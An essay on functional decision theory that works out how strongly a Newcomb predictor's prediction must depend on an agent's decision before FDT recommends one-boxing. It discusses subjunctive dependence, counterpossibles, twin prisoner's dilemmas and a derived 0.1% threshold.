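# How accurate a predictor must be before functional decision theory recommends one-boxing or a self-harming act

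## Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of her decision function, a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She picks the output with the best expected consequences, including its effect on anyone who has predicted it, even if they made the prediction long ago.

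FDT gives the same advice as the older causal and evidential decision theories (CDT and EDT) when nothing correlates with the agent's act except what the act causes. The theories can disagree when a predictor is involved. It is hard to say how accurate a predictor must be before FDT's advice changes, because a predictor can be right nearly always even when her predictions don't depend on what the agent decides.

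### The two boxes

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar past predictions put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The predictor has since left, so the contents of box B are already fixed.

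That gives four possible outcomes. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. A two-boxer gets $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares let the dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so the extra $1,000 is worth as much to an agent who gets the million as to one who doesn't.

The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers usually leave rich, while two-boxers usually don't. Two-boxers argue that whatever box B already holds, an agent who takes both boxes gets that amount plus $1,000.

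### One sum, three probabilities

All three theories rank options by expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A fair coin toss for $100 has an expected utility of 50. In Newcomb's problem the sums are just as short. Write q for the probability that box B is full on the supposition that the agent one-boxes, and r for the probability that it is full on the supposition that she two-boxes. Then:

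- expected utility of one-boxing = q × 1,000,000
- expected utility of two-boxing = r × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The theories differ on what "on the supposition that" means, and so on the values of q and r. The philosopher William MacAskill compares them in roughly this way in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using the same kind of sum for each theory but a different probability.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely box B is to be full given that she one-boxes (q) and given that she two-boxes (r). If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of player, q is 0.99 and r is 0.01. One-boxing is then worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

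CDT evaluates an act only by what it causes. Taking box A cannot empty box B, so q and r are equal, and two-boxing is worth exactly 1,000 more than one-boxing regardless of the predictor's accuracy. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or always. If she knows she will two-box, she also expects to find box B empty.

FDT evaluates the output of the decision function instead of the act. It compares the probability that box B is full if this function returns "one-box" with the probability if it returns "two-box". The predictor has an accurate model of the function, so if the function's output were different, the model's output and the prediction would be different too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. At 99% reliability, q is again 0.99 and r is 0.01, so FDT recommends one-boxing by the same margin as EDT. MacAskill, who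 gives the FDT probability its own symbol, says he is not claiming that its meaning is clear.

EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on the smoking lesion, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion gives people a love of smoking and also, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because choosing to smoke would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. The lesion contains no model of the agent's decision function, so when an FDT agent imagines that function returning a different answer, her chance of cancer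 does not change.

To show that the two problems differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine selling binding commitments to a CDT agent. She would want a commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction, since it raises her chance of getting a million dollars. But she would turn down a commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads, since it doesn't improve her chance of survival.

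FDT's advice therefore depends on why choice and prediction match, not only on how often they do. FDT gives full weight to a strong correlation between choice and outcome in Newcomb's problem but none in the smoking lesion problem.

Whether FDT is the right theory is a separate dispute. The standard defence of two-boxing, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. They reply that the predictor pays for the act she expects, however the agent chooses it, so anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box. MacAskill objects that judging the theories by how much their followers win in the disputed cases begs the question, because two-boxers also claim to maximize expected utility but define it differently. Someone who agrees with MacAskill can still work out what FDT recommends at a given level of accuracy,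 and MacAskill himself needs to do so to criticize the recommendation.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares state the problem with one figure for the predictor's accuracy, a past record of 99% correct predictions. The calculations above used two probabilities, that the box is full for a one-boxer and that it is empty for a two-boxer, and set both at 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same when they describe the agent as considering only "one-box and 99% likely full" and "two-box and 99% likely empty". It is fair to stipulate both probabilities in a thought experiment, but they do not follow from the predictor's record.

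A predictor's accuracy can mean the share of all its predictions that are right, the share that are right among people who one-box, or the share that are right among people who two-box. Suppose 1,000 people play and the predictor is right about 990 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this could happen, with the average payoff for one-boxers and two-boxers in each.

| The 1,000 players | Right among one-boxers | Right among two-boxers | Right overall | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
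|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half one-box, and the errors fall evenly | 495 of 500 (99%) | 495 of 500 (99%) | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Most one-box, and every error concerns a two-boxer | 980 of 980 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 99% | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
| Most two-box, and the predictor predicts "two-box" for everyone | 0 of 10 (0%) | 990 of 990 (100%) | 99% | $0 | $1,000 |

The top row is the version of the problem people usually have in mind. In the middle row, one-boxers still do much better, but half the two-boxers get the full $1,001,000, and the gap between the groups' average winnings shrinks from $979,000 to $499,000. The bottom row is the worrying one because the predictor simply predicts two-boxing for every player. She is right 99% of the time because two-boxing is common, and every one-boxer leaves with nothing. Nobody's decision affects her prediction in any sense, so two-boxing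 is worth an extra $1,000, and EDT, CDT and FDT would all recommend it to a player who knew how she worked.

The arithmetic behind the table is a weighted average. If s is the share of players who one-box, then

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy among one-boxers) + (1 − s) × (accuracy among two-boxers).

A predictor's overall accuracy does not determine its accuracy among one-boxers and among two-boxers, but it does limit both. Suppose a predictor makes ten errors in 1,000 games. If 500 players one-box, its accuracy among them is at least 98%, even if all ten errors involve them. If only 20 one-box, it could be as low as 50%, and if ten or fewer do, it could be zero. The overall rate therefore limits accuracy much more tightly for common kinds of player than for rare ones. An agent who wants to use a predictor's record has to consider whether her kind is common or rare, and people who choose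 by working through functional decision theory may well be rare.

The same ambiguity affects MacAskill's remark that the predictor "doesn't even need to be very reliable" and only has to be better than chance for a Newcomb problem to arise. The predictor in the bottom row is far better than a coin toss but no better than a fixed guess, and her players do not face a Newcomb problem in any interesting sense. For the remark to hold, the predictor must fill the box more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers, and by enough to outweigh the $1,000 in box A.

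An EDT agent with no other information about herself would need to know only the predictor's accuracy among one-boxers and among two-boxers. An FDT agent would also need to know how the predictor makes its predictions, because the two accuracy figures only show how often predictions matched choices. A predictor could be 99% accurate in both groups by detecting a trait that is merely correlated with one-boxing, much as the lesion is correlated with smoking.

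### Where the question comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares name several people who had earlier ideas similar to FDT, including the philosophers David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. They say their own contribution is a single rule that needs no adjustment from case to case. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents FDT and claims that FDT agents outperform those of CDT and EDT "in the presence of accurate predictors".

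Most statements of functional decision theory describe the predictor's accuracy with an adjective instead of a number. For example, a correspondent whose comments appear in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested that the older theories are not so much wrong as unable to formalize problems with "high-performance predictors", and that the solution is to intervene on the agent's algorithm instead of her action. We need a number for "high-performance" to determine when the theory recommends one-boxing or a self-harming act.

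In an extreme case from his critique of FDT, MacAskill argues that the theory tells an agent to take a box that visibly holds a bomb in order to save $100. The bomb is there because a predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions predicted that she would not take that box. A self-harming act is one that, like this one, leaves the agent worse off given what she can already see.

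Two years later, the forum user Heighn replied in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021). Heighn accepted that FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb and defended the recommendation, arguing that an agent disposed to choose that way will almost never encounter a bomb. The post drew more than 200 comments, many about whether anyone could sanely take that box.

One commenter under Heighn's post considered the ways the predictor might behave and concluded that FDT does recommend taking the bomb if the predictor is hostile but stays within the stated error rate. The commenter withdrew this analysis after rereading the problem. MacAskill's text gives a failure rate but does not specify what the rate covers. The commenter had taken it as a limit that holds in every situation the predictor might face, but now thought it described only an unspecified sample of situations. On that reading,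 the commenter wrote, FDT recommends paying the $100.

This is a note added to a forum comment, so its only support is its argument, but it addresses a point that both MacAskill and Heighn had passed over. They disagree about whether FDT's advice is sane, but both assume that the stated error rate is enough to establish what that advice is. If the commenter is right, even an error rate of one in a trillion trillion may not be enough, for much the same reason that 99% was not enough for the ten one-boxers in the table.

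How strongly must a prediction depend on the agent's decision function before FDT recommends one-boxing or a self-harming act? And what evidence, beyond a long record of correct predictions, could show that a particular agent's choice and the prediction are connected that strongly?

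## Subjunctive dependence between a decision and a prediction

### Two calculators, a scribe and a coat of paint

FDT rests on a relation called subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define using the example of two calculators. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Suppose someone enters 6288 + 1048 on two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336, even if their designs differ and no signal passes between them. "Subjunctive" refers to what would be the case. If the sum were different, both displays would be different.

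In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are like two calculators working out the same sum. The model might be a simulation, some notes on paper or a picture in the predictor's head. If the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances and the model is perfect, the model gives whatever answer she gives.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. Her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. The two calculators on opposite sides of the globe have no such causal link. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but their agreement doesn't require a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that calculators on opposite sides of the universe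 would also agree if humans and aliens had each worked out arithmetic for themselves.

Subjunctive dependence also differs from causation in that it can run both ways. If A causes B, B does not cause A, but as one commenter noted under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can truly say both "if I chose this, my simulation would too" and "if my simulation chose this, I would too".

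Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the Paris one had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink, so their colours are only statistically correlated. In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation has a common cause, because the lesion produces both the love of smoking and the cancer. But this isn't subjunctive dependence either, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

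Two answers can match without subjunctive dependence between them. A sign painted with "7336" agrees with a calculator that adds 6288 and 1048, but it would read 7336 whatever the sum was. A predictor who predicts "two-box" for every player is like the sign. We can tell the sign from a calculator by trying other sums, and a fixed guess from a real prediction by watching the predictor with other players. But nobody can make 6288 + 1048 come out differently to see whether the display changes, or make an agent's decision function give a different output on the same input, so evidence for subjunctive dependence is always indirect.

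### The formula and its graph

When an FDT agent imagines a different output of her decision function, she changes only what depends on that output and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

- x is what the agent has observed, and P is her probability distribution. P covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.
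- G is a graph. It has a node for each variable, and arrows that show which variables change when another one does.
- "FDT(P, G, x)" in quotation marks (the original uses underlining) is the node for the output of the agent's own decision function, given these beliefs, this graph and these observations.
- do( … = a ) is an intervention, an operation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets the node to a, follows the arrows outward and recalculates each node she reaches. She leaves the other nodes alone.
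- V is the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. The term argmaxₐ picks the action a for which that value is highest.

In Levinstein and Soares's five-node graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to the act and the prediction, from the prediction to box B, and from both the act and box B to the payoff. To evaluate one-boxing, an FDT agent sets the function's output to "one-box" and follows the arrows: she takes one box, the predictor has foreseen this, and box B is full. If she sets the output to "two-box", box B is empty. A CDT agent intervenes on the act instead. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the contents of box B stay the same.

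After a new observation, a CDT agent updates her probabilities and intervenes on the same node as before, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a different node, the one for her function's output given that observation. This difference matters in problems where the agent can see what the predictor has done.

The formula refers to itself because the agent's model has to include a node for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. This is harmless because she can name the output without knowing its value in advance, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

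A more serious difficulty is how to get the graph. Pearl explains how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a similar account for the other arrows that FDT needs, so Yudkowsky and Soares require someone to supply the graph. They call finding the structure of subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, similarly argued in a comment on MacAskill's critique that all the difficulty lies in getting from the English description of a problem to the graph.

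FDT's recommendation can depend on how a case is modelled, as an example from Levinstein and Soares shows. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. She would like a world without psychopaths but much prefers to stay alive. Levinstein and Soares say the case can be modelled in several ways, but they favour an arrow from her decision function to her being a psychopath, because they take psychopaths to be just people disposed to act in certain ways. An FDT agent with this graph doesn't press the button, because if she did she would be a psychopath. But the description of the case also fits a graph in which psychopathy is a condition that partly controls what she does, much like a lesion, and her decision has no effect on whether she has it.

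For Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction because the predictor is accurate. They reason that she must be running an algorithm that correlates very highly with the agent's. That doesn't follow from a 99% record, because a predictor who always says "two-box" can have the same record if 99% of agents two-box, and her graph has no arrow from the function to the prediction.

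### How the model allows for error

If the prediction in the graph always copies the function's output, the predictor can never be wrong. To fit the predictor's 99% record, Yudkowsky and Soares add a separate node that is "accurate" with probability 0.99 and "inaccurate" with probability 0.01. The prediction matches the agent's choice if the node is "accurate" and is the opposite if it is "inaccurate". The probability of a full box is therefore 0.99 if the function returns "one-box" and 0.01 if it returns "two-box".

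We can call the difference between those two probabilities, here 0.98, the degree of dependence, since it measures how strongly the prediction depends on the decision. If it is 1, the contents of the box always follow the function's output, and if it is 0, the output makes no difference to them.

A predictor could also reach these figures by running a perfect model of the agent in 98 games out of 100 and tossing a coin in the other two. Half of her tosses turn out right, so she is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The degree of dependence is again 0.98, which here is the share of games in which she models the agent.

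No arrow leads into the accuracy node in either version of the graph, because the predictor is assumed to be equally likely to make a mistake whatever the agent's function returns. If she were worse at recognizing two-boxers than one-boxers, the graph would need an arrow from the decision function to the accuracy node.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an imperfect model, or an agent who behaves partly at random, weakens the dependence without eliminating it. A cosmic ray might strike one of the two calculators and change its answer, but someone who has seen the other display can still be fairly sure what this one shows. That inference alone doesn't establish dependence, since one can also infer from someone's smoking that she probably has the lesion. Their better argument is that the two answers must logically agree unless one of the calculators has made an error. This works for a system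 that computes the right function and occasionally breaks down, but it isn't clear that it works for a predictor whose model differs systematically from the agent.

### Imagining a different answer to a sum

What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, then "FDT returns 'two-box'" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". An FDT agent must still compare both outputs, so one of the cases she considers is logically impossible. A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is a counterpossible, and there is no accepted account of which counterpossibles are true.

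Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why supposing that FDT has an output it doesn't actually have is a problem. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like that, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

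He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would still obey the rules of probability after such a supposition. Presumably she remains certain of the basic laws of arithmetic, but some of those laws entail that the supposition is false. Probability theory requires her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she would have to be certain that the supposition is false.

His remaining worry is about the scope of supposing that FDT gives a different answer in one problem. The supposition is about a function, wherever and whenever anyone computes it, so it may also change the function's answers in other problems. If it does, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another situation.

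MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and concludes that it would have no atoms or electrons because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't want their agent to weigh a million dollars against the loss of all atoms. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five readings of the same supposition, including that no number equals itself, that addition has an exception for this pair of numbers, and that the numeral "1048" stands for a different number. The supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing can be read in similar ways, and each reading changes something different about the world.

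Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also doesn't need a general theory of such reasoning. She only needs to know how this predictor's prediction would change if her own function had a different output, which people seem able to judge in practice.

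The comparison with mathematicians is fair while the agent is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what her function will return, just as they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent to be nearly certain that she one-boxes once she has followed the argument. If she then considers two-boxing, she is reasoning about the consequences of something she believes to be impossible, and the comparison is much less useful.

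Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, thinks logical induction partly answers Schwarz's kind of worry about probability. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and it doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. But so far, Demski wrote, it has only produced a conditional closer in spirit to EDT. He said the problem of counterpossibles would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he argued that none could, because physics is mathematics and so CDT's questions about what an act would cause are ultimately mathematical too. Another commenter objected that one can ask what would happen if a physical system suddenly changed its state without supposing that any mathematics is different. Demski then withdrew the argument, which leaves CDT ahead on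 this point.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes a more speculative solution, though its author doubts it will work. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1. So we could look for the suppositions that lead to such proofs and rule them out, and the one that remained would be FDT's recommendation. But this method only identifies what a function returns, and it would identify two-boxing just as readily for a function that two-boxes. It doesn't compare consequences, which is how the agent was supposed to reach her output.

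Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose something false but possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using some other decision function instead of her own. They rejected it because the predictor modelled the function she actually has. To get a different prediction, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one, which again means imagining that a function has an output it doesn't have. This objection is good if the other function replaces hers only at the moment of choice, but it is weaker if she imagines having had the other function all along, since the predictor would then have modelled that one.

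### Whether two processes compute the same function

Even a complete theory of counterpossibles would need a fact about which systems compute the agent's decision function. MacAskill argues that there is no such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not, so it shows −7336 for our sum. We could say that it adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, or that a minus sign abroad marks a positive number and the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. If so, it is also arbitrary whether the predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one-boxing under one description and two-boxing under another.

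Heighn answers in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* that the calculators run different algorithms but share a component. Both work out the correct sum, and one then changes the sign, so both depend on the same function however people read the display. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on MacAskill's critique, says that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each one's outputs can be translated into the other's. If the simulation produces "deux boîtes" where the agent produces "two-box", the agent can compare that pair of outputs with the pair for one-boxing. Armstrong says she can also ignore differences in speed and power use between herself and her simulation unless the problem makes them relevant.

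These replies seem to me to deal with the minus signs. I would add only that the predictor's own behaviour fixes the translation.

 Whatever symbol her simulation produces, she has some rule for turning it into a full box or an empty one.

MacAskill raises a harder version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's steps, and a great many processes qualify if any mapping is allowed. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who imagined a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy, and that difference could easily matter more than the contents of the two boxes. Heighn's shared component doesn't solve this problem, because under some mapping the economy contains that component too. Armstrong would call the economy irrelevant, but he could only do so if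 he already knew what depends on the decision.

Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, which he counts among the main obstacles to finding one. He thinks other people need such an account too, because anyone who believes that an organism's suffering depends on what it computes needs facts about which computations are running. He mentions simple formal models in which the problem doesn't arise, including one where the agent's alternatives come from what she can prove about her own action. He also suggests that the structure of dependence may be subjective, as many people think probabilities are, though he admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less. If so, an agent assigns a degree of dependence according to her own model of the situation, and two agents who agree about a predictor's record could assign different degrees.

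### Agents who are similar but not identical

Real agents rarely have exact duplicates. The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, who choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. For each player this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. If the twins compute exactly the same function, FDT recommends that they cooperate.

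Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this result is fragile. Realistic agents can only approximate a decision theory, and each will use a slightly different algorithm to do it. Kollin argues that if FDT works by intervening on an algorithm's output, it does not ensure that two such agents cooperate.

Cooperation can fail if each agent's algorithm has its own node in the graph. Suppose the algorithms are alike because both descend from the same theory, so arrows run from the theory to both nodes. An agent who intervenes on her own node changes nothing upstream of it, so the other agent's output stays the same and she gains an extra $1,000 by defecting. Likewise, the smoker leaves the lesion out of her calculation because intervening on her choice doesn't change whether she has it.

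She could instead intervene on the shared theory and treat both algorithms as slightly faulty copies of it. That would preserve most of the dependence, but she would need a reason to think that she is choosing the theory's output rather than her own algorithm's. Levinstein and Soares say that an agent's output should still vary with that of a decent approximation of her. They also say that nobody has a full theory of similarity between algorithms, and without one their claim is a requirement on a future theory rather than a result.

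Kollin prefers to drop the intervention and use conditional probability. The agent asks how likely the other is to cooperate given that her own algorithm returns "cooperate", and for two very similar algorithms the answer is "very likely". However, Yudkowsky and Soares note that probabilities conditional on false logical statements have no formal definition. Dropping the intervention also removes the distinction between a predictor and a lesion, because conditional probabilities reflect both correlations. An agent who relies on them therefore needs another reason to smoke. One candidate is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who already knows how strongly she wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice.

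Measuring how often copies agree with an agent doesn't show how many of them would have chosen differently if her decision function had. Suppose a machine copies an agent but destroys one neuron in every 100,000 at random. We could make thousands of copies, give them all the same choice and count how many agree with the original. That count would measure how accurately a copy predicts her. But if she cooperates, it would include any copies too damaged to do anything else, and those would have cooperated even if her function had chosen differently.

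### Changing the agent's source code

Since 2020, some participants in the forum debates have looked for a definition that avoids both shared functions and impossible suppositions. One proposal is that a prediction depends on an agent's decision to the extent that the two would still match if her source code, the program that produces her decisions, were changed. Suppose a designer can rewrite the program before the predictor starts work. If the predictor reads the code, runs it or watches how the agent behaves in earlier games, a rewrite that changes the decision will also change the prediction, so the two still match. If the predictor goes by the agent's nationality, the designer can change the decision without changing the prediction.

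This test involves nothing impossible, because agents with other programs could exist. It resembles Schwarz's suggestion about kinds of agent, and the commitments that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined selling to a CDT agent before the prediction. It also covers predictors who rely on past behaviour without any model of how the agent reasons. Some defenders of the original definition say it already covers these predictors, because the past behaviour came from the same decision procedure, but this is disputed.

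Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only agents who pick the alphabetically first option because it comes first. A designer would do well to write an agent that chooses this way, but the reward depends on how the agent decides, not on what she decides. To measure dependence on the decision, the designer should therefore make only changes that alter the agent's choice in the problem at hand, then check whether the prediction changes too.

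Even with that restriction, the two definitions give different answers for the calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Reprogramming our calculator would not affect the aliens' calculator, so by the source-code test neither depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares count both as dependent on the same arithmetic. The definitions also differ on the prisoner's dilemma. If one player is a copy of the other, changing the original before the copying changes both, so the source-code test supports cooperation. If two programmers wrote similar agents independently, the test supports defection. The definitions give the same answer for a Newcomb predictor who builds an accurate model by studying the agent herself. The prediction would have been different if the agent's function had returned something else, or if she had run a program that chose differently.

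## How much dependence one-boxing requires

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, FDT recommends one-boxing if the degree of dependence is above 0.001. A predictor can therefore be wrong almost half the time and still give an FDT agent reason to one-box. But even 99% accuracy gives the agent no reason to one-box if the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision.

### Deriving the 0.1% threshold

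As before, q is the probability that box B is full if the agent's decision function returns "one-box", and r is the probability that it is full if the function returns "two-box". FDT recommends one-boxing when

q × 1,000,000 > r × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Subtracting r × 1,000,000 from both sides gives

(q − r) × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

and dividing by 1,000,000 gives

q − r > 0.001.

The left-hand side is the degree of dependence, so the threshold is 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the two options are worth the same. Only the difference between q and r matters. If the box is 90% likely to be full for an agent who one-boxes and 89.8% likely for one who two-boxes, one-boxing adds 0.2% of a million dollars, or $2,000, at a cost of $1,000. The result is the same if the two probabilities are 0.2% and zero, although the agent who one-boxes will then almost certainly get nothing.

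To turn this into an accuracy figure, we have to assume that all the predictor's accuracy comes from dependence. That means her success rate among one-boxers is also the probability that she would be right if this agent's function returned "one-box", and the same goes for two-boxing. Suppose also that she is right with probability p about either kind of player. Then q is p, r is 1 − p, and the degree of dependence is 2p − 1, which is more than 0.001 when p is more than 0.5005. The break-even accuracy is therefore 50.05%, or 5,005 correct predictions in 10,000 games, and an FDT agent has reason to one-box if the predictor does any better.

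If the errors are not symmetric, we need both success rates. Write p₁ for the predictor's accuracy among one-boxers and p₂ for her accuracy among two-boxers. Now q is p₁ and r is 1 − p₂, so the condition becomes

p₁ + p₂ > 1.001.

Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing against a predictor who recognizes 99% of two-boxers but only 2% of one-boxers, because her two rates add up to 1.01. One-boxing is then worth $20,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The theory recommends two-boxing against a predictor who recognizes 95% of one-boxers and 5% of two-boxers, because she fills the box 95% of the time for everyone and two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more.

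For Yudkowsky and Soares's 99% predictor, the degree of dependence is 0.98, which is 980 times the threshold. One-boxing should therefore be worth 0.98 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = $979,000 more than two-boxing, which matches their figures of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They also give $999,000 as the value of one-boxing for an EDT agent, but that must be a slip, since the probability is again 0.99. Box A would have to hold more than $980,000 before FDT recommended two-boxing against this predictor.

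For other prizes, the threshold is the amount in box A divided by the amount that box B may hold.

| Box A | Box B, if full | Degree of dependence needed | Accuracy needed if errors are symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% | 50.5% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 55% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 50% | 75% |
| $1,000 | $1,010 | 99% | 99.5% |

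MacAskill's remark that a predictor need only beat chance is nearly true for Nozick's prizes but far from true for those in the lower rows. The 99% predictor would not be accurate enough for the last row. If the two boxes hold equal amounts, even a perfect predictor gives an agent no reason to prefer one-boxing.

The same threshold applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma. FDT recommends cooperating with a damaged copy if the agent's output changes the chance that the copy cooperates by more than 0.1 percentage points.

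All of this assumes that utility is proportional to dollars. The threshold is higher for someone who badly needs $1,000. Suppose the money would pay for an urgent operation, so that having $1,000 rather than nothing is worth a tenth as much to her as having $1,000,000. If box B is sure to be empty when she two-boxes, she should one-box only if doing so gives her more than a 10% chance of finding it full.

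### Three predictors

Suppose a predictor runs a perfect simulation of the player in 1% of games and tosses a coin in the others. The predictor is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But the degree of dependence is 1%, ten times the minimum for FDT to recommend one-boxing, and the expected value of one-boxing is $505,000, against $496,000 for two-boxing. This assumes that the player can't tell which games involve a simulation. If the player knew that a coin toss had decided the prediction in this game, FDT would recommend two-boxing.

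The predictor can be even less accurate than this. If she assumes "two-box" whenever she doesn't run a simulation, the box is full 1% of the time for a one-boxer and never for a two-boxer. FDT still recommends one-boxing, because its expected payoff is $10,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. If all her players follow this advice, she will be wrong in 99% of games.

At the other extreme, a predictor predicts "two-box" for everyone and is right 99% of the time because 99% of people two-box. The prediction does not depend at all on the agent's decision, so FDT recommends taking both boxes.

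In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only the player's nationality, and suggests that perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He gives no figures, but suppose that 99% of Scots one-box, 99% of the English two-box, and equal numbers of each play. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English player. She predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers correctly, so her accuracy doesn't distinguish her from the predictor in the standard problem. But a Scot who two-boxes gets $1,001,000, and an English player who one-boxes gets nothing. If nationality doesn't depend on a player's decision function, neither does the prediction, so the degree of dependence is zero.

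| Predictor | Right among one-boxers | Right among two-boxers | Right overall | Degree of dependence | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates 1% of players, tosses a coin for the rest | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 1% | One-boxing |
| Always predicts "two-box", and 99% of players two-box | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0 | Two-boxing |
| Goes by nationality | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 | Two-boxing |

One participant in the forum debates made the same point more generally: a predictor can be nearly perfect by some measures without any subjunctive dependence, while a comparatively poor predictor can have enough, because one-boxing requires only 0.1% dependence.

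### Why a track record cannot settle the matter

We could detect the predictor who always predicts "two-box" from a record that lists one-boxers and two-boxers separately, because her success rates for the two groups add up to exactly 1. To detect the predictor who goes by nationality, we would also have to sort the players by nationality and notice that every English one-boxer had found an empty box. As a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observed, even EDT might recommend two-boxing to a player who knew this and knew that she was English. But we would have to suspect nationality already to sort the record this way, and the predictor might be using a trait that nobody has recorded.

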